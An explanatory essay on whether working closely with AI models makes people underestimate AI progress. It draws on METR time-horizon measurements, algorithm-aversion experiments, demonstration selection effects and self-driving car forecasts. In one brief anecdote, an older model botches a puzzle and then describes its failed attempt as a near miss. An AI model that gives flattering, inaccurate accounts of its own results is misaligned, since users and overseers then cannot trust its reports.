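# Does working closely with AI models make people underestimate AI progress?

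## What is being claimed about closeness and judgement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved quickly since about 2020, and people who follow the field disagree about how fast they will keep improving. Part of the disagreement is about how working with models affects a person's forecasts. Some argue that practitioners, who build, test or deploy machine-learning systems (software that learns from data), expect too little because the failures they see every day lower their expectations for the next few years. Others argue that daily contact keeps practitioners' forecasts realistic, and that outsiders, who know AI mainly through demonstrations, news or casual use, expect too much. Legislators, journalists and investors tend to ask practitioners what is coming, so a bias among practitioners would affect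 many other people's expectations.

### The two claims

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued against trusting practitioners' intuitions. He claimed there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In his view, a fire alarm mostly makes it socially safe to leave. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, students alone in a room that filled with smoke responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky expected no event in AI research to give everyone similar permission to act, partly because of the way researchers judge how far away AGI is.

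He listed three reasons that heads of laboratories and other senior researchers gave in popular articles for thinking AGI was decades away. They did not know how to build it with current tools. They found current results extremely hard to get, and thought the public had no idea how much work they took. And they spent enough time with AI systems to know how stupid the systems still were.

Yudkowsky answered the complaint about labour by pointing to how fast tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer-science student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. So anything specialists can do at all will probably be easy within a few years. The specialists won't feel this, because by then they will be working on something else that is barely possible. Their work will feel just as hard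 every year, so they can't use that feeling to judge how near AGI is. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers who said AGI was decades away were reporting how hard it would feel to build with their current tools. As for researchers' first-hand knowledge of how stupid the systems are, he argued that an AI that seems smart in conversation would already be close to AGI, so a researcher who waits for one will get the warning too late.

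People who repeat this argument tend to overstate it. Yudkowsky expected outsiders to forecast worse than practitioners, because even the best-informed people can misjudge a breakthrough and everyone else has less to go on. Wilbur Wright, he noted, thought powered flight was fifty years off two years before he flew. Yudkowsky was criticising the habit of estimating a date from how hard today's work feels, which a practitioner avoids by looking at how fast the tools have improved. He also said that the problem feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before, so the feeling is no evidence that "decades" is too long or too short. Showing that practitioners underestimate progress would take evidence about actual forecasts, and he had little of it in 2017.

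Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a recent version of the claim in 2025, titled *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He complained that people watch a model make mistakes at programming, conclude that AI will never do such work at a human level, and forget that a few years earlier the attempt would have been science fiction. But he had commentators in mind as much as engineers, and he is about as close to the best models as anyone can be. His post is therefore awkward evidence that closeness makes people underestimate progress, and better fits the narrower idea that people go wrong when they attend to present errors and ignore the trend.

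The reverse claim is that people who see AI from a distance are too easily impressed by it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that publicity for a mostly careful technical report on AI abilities dropped its qualifications, and that people on Twitter then exaggerated its findings further. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long warned against inferring general competence from one good performance. On this view, practitioners are better judges because they see what happens after the demonstration ends.

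### Four kinds of closeness

People described as "close to AI" may have little in common. Staff who train frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, see new models before the public does, so they observe a different rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed at all.

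Engineers who build products on released models get a steady stream of complaints about a feature that fails one time in ten. They learn a lot about reliability, meaning how consistently a system does something, and less about capability, meaning what it can do at its best. Academic researchers may understand the methods as well as anyone, but they often work with smaller or older models because few universities can pay for the largest training runs. A radiologist or tax lawyer whose profession has started to use models is close to the task. She can tell good work from work that only looks good, perhaps better than the people who trained the model, but she may have no idea what the next model will do.

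Even within one company, two people using the same model could honestly report opposite opinions of it, because their impressions depend on the work they give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own use of coding agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. The agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

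### Level, rate and METR's yardstick

A failure shows how good an AI system is today at one kind of task. A forecast also depends on how fast AI is improving, which nobody can see in a day's work.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put both on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs each model on every task six times. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length and finds the length where the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, so a model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in far less time.

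Performance also varies widely among tasks of similar length, which the number doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone whose work fell in the failing third would have seen the model fail every time, despite its horizon of over two hours.

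If the horizon doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it stands at *h* × 2^(*t*/*D*), where *h* is today's horizon. Starting from a one-hour horizon, models will reach about 11 hours in two years if the doubling time is seven months, and 64 hours if it is four. So two forecasters who agree on today's horizon can differ sixfold in their two-year forecasts. A mistake about today's horizon has a smaller effect. Someone who thinks it is half an hour when it is really an hour stays one doubling behind for as long as the trend holds, so every date he gives is four to seven months late. Seeing models fail every day could easily lead someone to underestimate today's horizon with only a small effect on his forecasts. For closeness to cause a large underestimate, it has to distort his estimate of the doubling time as well.

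The first four figures below come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, using an enlarged set of tasks. They predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. The last two come from METR's running record.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
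| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These numbers are less certain than they look. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, but the same model's horizon was more than 50% longer on the enlarged set. Estimates of the doubling time have also varied. The 2025 paper gave about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR's re-measurement in January 2026 left the figure for the whole series at 196 days, but found 89 days for the period since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated from the earlier data that it was roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. All of these estimates show the trend speeding up,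 but by different amounts.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The curve is hard to fit when a model can do nearly every task. METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The models kept improving on work that a computer can check but lagged on work that needs judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a time horizon of about a working week and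 a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Critics doubt that the scale measures what people care about. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. When the horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where is my ten minute AGI* why people were still writing their own emails. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than a projection of METR's trend. Some of that gap comes from METR's method, which times people who have no prior context for a task, as a new hire would, and an insider would be quicker. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, or some twenty months at four months each.

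Naam's more damaging charge is that the gap is widening, which would make it an error about the rate of progress. OpenAI's figures support him only in part. Between March and October 2026, its agents went from 23% to 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones, which implies more than one doubling in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. Both findings can be right if reliability is rising more slowly than capability. A product engineer and a reader of METR's main chart would then disagree about the rate without either being careless. There may be no neutral scale for settling that disagreement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that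 a rate is meaningful only if the steps on the scale are equal, and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

### What would count as an underestimate

People underestimate progress when they forecast less of it than later occurs. Forecasting less than other people do is not enough, because the other people may be wrong. Vague forecasts such as "decades away" are hard to use because nobody can score them for decades. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes asking a conference panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen within two years. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best recent result was in the 50 to 60% range. The Winograd forecast could be proved wrong because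 it had a number and a deadline. A few months later, a new result brought a large gain but was still short of 80%.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety group Redwood Research, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had seen fairly compelling arguments that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but the measured value for GPT-5 that month was a little over two. For 2026, Mowshowitz reports, Greenblatt expected AI R&D to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The comparison is rough because METR credited AI with only about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders also cannot check it fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

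Practitioners can also overestimate progress. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model sped up their work by as much as 12 times, though METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. So there are more possibilities than the two claims suggest. A survey in which practitioners expect slower progress than outsiders do would fit the first three rows below equally well, and only the actual outcome could show which one is correct.

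| If this is true | Practitioners' forecasts | Outsiders' forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness hides progress; distance does no harm | Too low | About right | Above practitioners' forecasts, near outsiders' |
| Distance dazzles; closeness does no harm | About right | Too high | Near practitioners' forecasts, below outsiders' |
| Both claims | Too low | Too high | Between the two |
| Neither claim | About right or too high | About right or too low | No higher than practitioners' forecasts, no lower than outsiders' |
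| Everyone underestimates, and closeness is not the cause | Too low | Too low by as much | Above both |

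## How could seeing failures every day make someone underrate progress?

Seeing failures every day can make practitioners underrate progress by much only if it leads them to believe that improvement is slow. The simplest way this could happen is through a habit of judging progress by how often the model fails, which is misleading whenever the tasks also get harder.

### A failure rate that never moves

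Suppose an engineer gives a model 20 tasks a month and always picks tasks at its 50% time horizon. Shorter tasks have become routine, so she hands them over without thinking about them, and much longer ones aren't worth trying. The horizon is one hour at the start of January and doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates of METR's trend.

| Date | Length of each task | Failures out of 20 | Hours of human work in the failed tasks | Success rate if she went back to one-hour tasks |
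|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Start of May | 2 hours | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Start of September | 4 hours | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| End of December | 8 hours | 10 | 80 | 89% |

Half her tasks fail in January and half fail in December, although the December tasks are eight times longer. If she judges by the failure rate, she sees no progress. She may even feel that things have got worse, because the ten failures in December leave her with 80 hours of work to do herself, compared with ten hours in January.

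Going back to the January tasks would help, but less than one might expect. The last column assumes that the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task, so her success rate on one-hour tasks rises by 17 points in the first four months, 13 in the next four and 9 in the last four. The horizon doubled each time, but the shrinking gains look like a slowdown. If she compromises between the published trend and her own impression by assuming a doubling time of eight months, she will expect the horizon to grow eightfold in two years instead of 64-fold.

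This arithmetic doesn't show whether engineers actually judge progress by their failure rate. An engineer who remembers asking for one-hour jobs in January knows that something has changed. Many people also give a model the same work month after month, and they would see most of their failures disappear. The example applies best to people whose job is to push a model to its limits, like the specialists in Yudkowsky's argument.

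### Expectations that rise with the models

A software engineer made a more psychological argument in 2026, with a story about a professor who teaches creative writing to ten students. When the professor's wife asks about the class, he speaks kindly but generally about the bottom eight, who try hard and have vivid imaginations. The second-best student writes good prose but predictable plots. The best student exasperates him by starting scenes slightly too early, overusing adverbs in one story and avoiding them altogether in the next, and sounding too much like Cormac McCarthy. His wife has to ask whether this student, whom he ranked first, is any good.

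The engineer compares models to a teacher's best student, whose mistakes are frustrating because the teacher expects more of them. Two years earlier, he expected so little of models that their mistakes might have made him laugh but didn't frustrate him. Now that AI writes all his code, he pays most attention to the flaws that remain. He believes that this makes people appreciate each improvement less and then expect smaller improvements in future. Some colleagues he respects, who run swarms of coding agents better than he can, say that models won't replace human engineers within five or even ten years. He used to agree. Like the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, he expected a plateau, until he had trouble finding the gaps in ability that he had been relying on.

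He also compared two Anthropic models released less than five months apart, asking each to trick itself with a puzzle. The older one produced a memorable mess that at one point implied five minus one is two, then described its failed attempt as a near miss. The newer one's answer was adequate enough that he told readers not to bother with it. Mistakes make better stories than correct answers, so practitioners will mostly pass on anecdotes about mistakes, however good the models get.

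The story about the professor supports this last point better than it supports the engineer's main claim. The professor is irritated but still ranks the best student first, while his wife gets the wrong idea. Similarly, a practitioner's complaints could mislead the people who hear them while his own judgement stays sound. His rising expectations are also a sign that he has noticed the progress, since he wouldn't be annoyed by small flaws if he still thought the large ones were there. The engineer offers only his own experience and his disagreement with his colleagues as evidence that this annoyance leads to low forecasts. Nobody can yet say who is right about the next ten years.

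There is some experimental evidence that people take success for granted. In three experiments reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks while an AI system marked everyone it detected, and then rated the system. They rated it about 30 points lower if it missed someone, even when the person was barely visible, and about 12 points lower still when a human would have easily spotted the person. They rated it no higher for detecting fifteen people than for detecting one. Participants apparently started from a full score and only took points off.

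People may also give less weight to a run of successes when it comes from a machine. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of right and wrong predictions and told them the predictions came from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better past record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human.

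In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors that the researchers had planted. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if it came out right. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

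As the researchers expected, people bid less after seeing more errors, but the difference was small. Someone who expected the same success rate again and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People who saw the tool at its worst bid close to what it was worth, but those who saw it at its best bid far less than it was worth. Participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill, and others may have disliked gambling. Even so, a user whose valuation rises by six cents when the tool's value rises by 20 will notice only a fraction of its improvement. Each participant saw only one version, so the study can't show whether the same person would react this weakly to a tool that improved as they watched.

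### Old impressions and favourite methods

Some people underrate progress because they stop trying new models. If time horizons double every four months, a year-old impression describes a model with one eighth of the current horizon. Someone who tried a chatbot once, saw it botch a calculation and never went back has in effect assumed that progress stopped then, and their error grows every month. Someone who tries a current model once a year is never more than a year out of date.

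This is a plausible account of people who gave up on AI, but a weaker one of practitioners, who by definition keep using it. It could still apply to practitioners who use AI every day but not the most capable models, such as an engineer whose product runs on an older model because switching would mean retesting everything, or an academic who can afford only small models.

Using current AI tools seems to improve people's opinions of them. The professionals interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reported viewing AI tools more positively as they used them more, in every field the study covered, especially where their organisation had also adopted the tools. Those views may be too positive or still not positive enough. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use will not fully correct misjudgements, including overestimates, because a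 system's true ability is hard to learn even with feedback.

Researchers who develop their own methods have another reason to expect too little progress, which has more to do with pride than with seeing failures. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases this argument on 70 years of AI research. The computing power available to a researcher hardly changes during a typical project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress later levels off, while general methods based on search and learning keep improving because computing power keeps getting cheaper. By then, Sutton wrote, researchers have "psychological commitments" to their own approach.

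His best-known case is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a system built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They replied that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. In speech recognition, methods with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used far more computation. Computer vision researchers also dropped hand-designed features for neural networks that learn their own.

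A researcher in this position could underrate progress by extrapolating from his own approach when it is about to level off, or by refusing to count a rival's success as progress. But Sutton gives no dated forecasts from the researchers whose approaches lost, so we can't tell from his history how wrong they were, or whether they expected slow progress at all. He also chose his cases after the winners were known. And the chess researchers had a point, because computers took another 20 years to master Go. By then, learning from self-play mattered as well as search, though self-play had played little part in the 1997 chess program.

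Attachment to an approach can also push forecasts up, as it would for a researcher whose career depends on large language models, the approach that has been winning. The mechanism in *The Bitter Lesson* therefore fits a specialist in a displaced technique much better than an engineer who spends all day with the latest model.

### Experiments on watching a machine make mistakes

The best evidence that seeing errors has a distinct effect on how people judge machines comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with nearly 2,400 people, none involving chatbots. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real former students had done compared with their classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same data.

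Before the paid round, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results. Another group made its own predictions and then saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. In two of the other studies, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers instead of making predictions about students. Another study asked people to choose between the model's predictions and those of a different participant.

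The model was more accurate than people in every study. People made 15 to 29% more error in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Watching a human forecaster make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce willingness to bet on the human. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study this difference was not statistically significant.

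In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported from three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An engineer can likewise edit code a model has written before using it, so the 2015 result may exaggerate how quickly she would lose faith in the model.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with the 2015 studies, in which participants who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human, and seeing its errors reduced that confidence. The type of task also matters. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites research with over 56,000 participants in online field studies, which found that consumers discount an algorithm's advice on matters they regard as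 subjective.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict its performance on others. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

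For most random pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that did change people's estimates, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. Across 10,000 random pairs, the predicted chance that people would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people's beliefs about whether a model could answer a hard chemistry question hardly moved if it got a basic question about colour right, but were more likely to change if it got the colour question wrong.

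The numbers don't establish that people overreact to failure. People who expect a model to be right most of the time should learn more from a wrong answer, because it surprises them more. Another result in the same paper shows people overestimating a model. Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4, the strongest, scored best for a user willing to rely on a model when it is more likely right than wrong. It scored worst, behind much smaller models, for a user who wants to be 99% sure, because its good answers made people too confident about the others. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers expected people to generalise differently as they came to understand such systems better.

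Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. When AI fails at something easy for humans, it seems weak in general, and when it succeeds at something hard, it seems strong in general. Neither inference is safe, so people can err in both directions. In the paper's laboratory experiments, judging AI this way distorted people's beliefs and sometimes led them to poor decisions about adopting it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and that they tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

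If this carried over to practitioners, one silly mistake a day would lower their opinion of everything else. Anthis and colleagues tested part of this in their diagram experiment and mostly failed to find it. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could have been chance. In an exploratory analysis, after participants had seen five errors, mistakes on easy tasks were clearly much more damaging among those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Reading about AI is a poor substitute for working with it, but this pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity made silly mistakes matter more.

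Neither the 2015 studies nor the 2024 one tested forecasts of AI progress. The participants also had only a few minutes' experience with the systems, which never improved during that time. The closest evidence about expected progress comes from a side question in the 2015 paper. Participants thought that human forecasters were better than the statistical model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about that model. Anyone who assumed the same about language models, which their makers replace every few months, would expect far too little progress. But practitioners are the people most likely to know about the replacements.

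### What a person learns from failures

Failures are also evidence, so ignoring them is a mistake too. In the 2015 airline task, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly, while people who had watched the model expected 15.2. The true figure was 6.0. In the student task, people who had seen no forecasts thought 47% of the model's predictions would be within five percentiles of the truth, and those who had watched it said 28%. Judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. Seeing the mistakes made people's estimates more accurate, though still too generous. But they misjudged how the model compared with the human forecasters, who did worse.

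Something similar may happen to people who use chatbots. *A Bear Case*, an essay by a sceptic about AI progress, describes his first impression of Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches. Its summaries seemed dense and intelligent. Once he had learned to recognise the padding, he decided that most of them were poor, and they never impressed him that way again. He thinks his first impression was an illusion. The engineer with the creative-writing professor could say instead that the sceptic's expectations rose while the tool stayed as useful as before. Both would feel the same to the sceptic. Asking him to grade a mix of old and new reports without labels would help show which had happened, because he couldn't adjust his standards to a report's date.

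A practitioner may also know about kinds of mistakes that a trend line leaves out. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptical forecast, argues that all the recent gains have been in "shallow thinking", meaning recall and straightforward logic, and that language models are terrible at making new and useful connections. If that were right, a steep rise on a chart of tasks that need only recall and logic would not be evidence of progress on other tasks. The form of this argument is sound, but whether the failures that sceptics named have lasted can be checked against the record.

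Suppose that one task in ten, whatever its length, depends on something that models never get right, such as a requirement that exists only in a customer's head. In the engineer's example, the measured 50% horizon would then be a fifth shorter at every date, but it would still double every four months, so a reader of the chart would see nothing unusual. Yet no model would ever reach 95% success on tasks of any length, which would rule them out for a business that needed that rate. The engineer could discover this before anyone else by looking at short, old tasks that keep failing for the same reason after several new models have come out. Failures on tasks near the horizon wouldn't reveal it, because they occur whether or not models have such a permanent weakness.

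## How could watching from a distance make someone overrate progress?

Someone who sees AI only in demonstrations is unlikely to notice a permanent weakness, because companies don't demonstrate tasks their systems keep failing. A demonstration shows what a system did once, on a task its makers chose. The viewer has to guess how often it works and what else it can do, and there are good reasons to think many people guess too high.

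### From one performance to general ability

Rodney Brooks gave one reason in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). When we see a person do something well, we infer what else that person can do, and we are usually about right. Inverse's summary of the essay gives the example of a friend who points at some people and says they are playing football. We would assume that the friend knows a fair amount about football. Viewers assume the same of a machine that labels a photograph of the match, although the machine may be able to do nothing else. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks calls the resulting estimates "wildly overinflated".

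He had already described two cases in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015). Chess programs on a laptop outranked every human player but couldn't usefully explain to a learner why a move was good. An image-labelling program could correctly describe a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could locate the baby only roughly and could have mistaken a collage of body parts for a baby. It would have been useless to a robot that had to pick the baby up.

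In the same essay, Brooks also wrote that the program labelled images much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. If both claims are right, outsiders overrated what the program could do, and practitioners had underrated how fast such programs would improve.

Overrating the current level of AI, like underrating it, has a limited effect on a forecast's accuracy. Brooks's argument also applies less to a language model than to a program that could only label pictures. A system that can already do thousands of different tasks is more likely to manage the next one, though not as reliably as a person would.

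Overrating the rate of progress makes forecasts even less accurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described this kind of mistake in his last paper, *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). According to the encyclopaedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, the mistake is that AI researchers tend to treat an early success as a promise, or even a guarantee, of far larger ones. But calling something a first step assumes that the remaining steps are of the same kind. A program that translates 200 sentences about the weather may look like a hundredth of the way to translating 20,000 sentences on any subject, but the rest may depend on knowledge that the program cannot use.

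Dreyfus was criticising AI researchers, who were as close to the work as anyone. The New York Review of Books noted that his critique gave many examples of small early successes that led to overconfidence. Outsiders may be more prone to this fallacy because they rarely know how a team got its result, but researchers commit it too.

This criticism is harder to make against a trend with many measured points, such as METR's, but even those trends can stop. Inverse also relays Brooks's example of the iPod, whose largest version held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 160 in 2007. At that pace, a pocket device would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The newest iPhone that year held 256, partly because buyers had little use for more.

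### What a demonstration leaves out

Suppose a video generator produces a good clip 30% of the time, and its makers run it ten times and publish the best result. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so they will have at least one good clip about 97% of the time. The public sees that good clip, while a customer using the same generator gets a bad one 70% of the time.

The published clip is also a poor guide to improvement. If a later model succeeds 60% of the time, its makers are almost certain to get at least one good clip in ten attempts, but they were nearly certain to with the earlier model too. The demonstration therefore looks the same, even though the later model succeeds twice as often for customers.

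The longer the job, the further a buyer's results fall short of the demonstration, because demonstrations are usually much shorter and every step is another chance to fail. A process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, finishes without an error only about 37% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that a 10-step demonstration works | Chance that a 100-step job works |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
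| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a product gets each step right 99% of the time, someone who watches the demonstration will probably think it is nearly ready, even though it fails at the full job more often than not. The next improvement could then lead the same person to underrate progress. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step only raises the demonstration's success rate from 90% to 99%, but it makes the product usually succeed at the full job.

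These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A system that fixed nine in ten of its own mistakes would raise the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%. Sometimes people fix the mistakes out of sight. Brooks describes a chain of shops without checkouts where remote workers spent an hour or more on each customer, replaying video to work out what was in the basket. He also says remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars out of trouble every couple of minutes. An outsider who doesn't know about those workers will credit the machine with their work.

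### Knowing little about AI and welcoming it

*Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think*, a 2017 article in MIT Technology Review, warned that key advances could "dazzle the public, policymakers, and investors" into thinking that human-level AI was near. It gave no evidence of what any of those groups believed. Research on who welcomes AI only partly fills that gap.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compared people's factual knowledge about AI (AI literacy) with their inclination to use it (receptivity). They first compared 27 countries, using an index of AI skills and an Ipsos survey from late 2021. Receptivity was lower where skills were higher. In a country with twice another's score on the index, about six percentage points fewer people agreed with favourable statements about AI, or under four after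 adjusting for human development.

Five further studies gave individuals a multiple-choice test on AI. The correlations below follow from the test statistics that Tully and colleagues published.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
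| 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

AI literacy accounts for between about 0.5% and 10% of the differences in receptivity to AI. Tully and colleagues argue that people with lower literacy are more receptive because AI seems more magical to them. In their last study, with 1,006 members of a consumer panel, low scorers were keener on using AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, but high scorers were keener on using it for tasks that don't, such as checking facts.

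Receptivity is a wish to use something, not a belief about how good it is or will become. The American Marketing Association (2025), which publishes the journal, suggests in its discussion questions that the sense of magic may lead consumers to overestimate AI. Yet the low scorers in the study of 1,000 people rated AI as less capable than the high scorers did, and they feared it more. They may not have been watching from a distance either, since the online workers who scored lower reported using AI tools more often. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge without trying to change it, so they can't say whether teaching people about AI would make them less receptive to it.

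The closest thing to a forecast comes from the Ipsos survey, where people said whether they agreed that AI products would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. More people agreed in countries with less AI skill. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and the five years end in late 2026, so the people who agreed may prove more accurate than those who disagreed.

### Self-driving cars

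In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race run by the US Defense Department's research agency. No vehicle had finished a similar course the year before. In 2016 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, promised that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said that more than a million driverless taxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Brooks explains in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he started publishing dated predictions in 2018 because of the hype, with the press and the public expecting truck-driving jobs to disappear and roads to become safe.

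Good demonstrations were bound to mislead people about the safety of self-driving cars, because serious crashes are rare. In the areas where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still complete a 100-mile demonstration without an injury crash 99.6% of the time. Brooks adds that people use general knowledge to handle the many kinds of rare events on roads, such as tornadoes and windblown sheets of styrofoam, while a driving system may have to learn them one by one.

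The missed deadlines are weaker evidence against outsiders than they seem. Musk ran the company building the cars, and the public mostly believed people like him. He also had investors and customers to impress, so his promises may not have been his honest forecasts.

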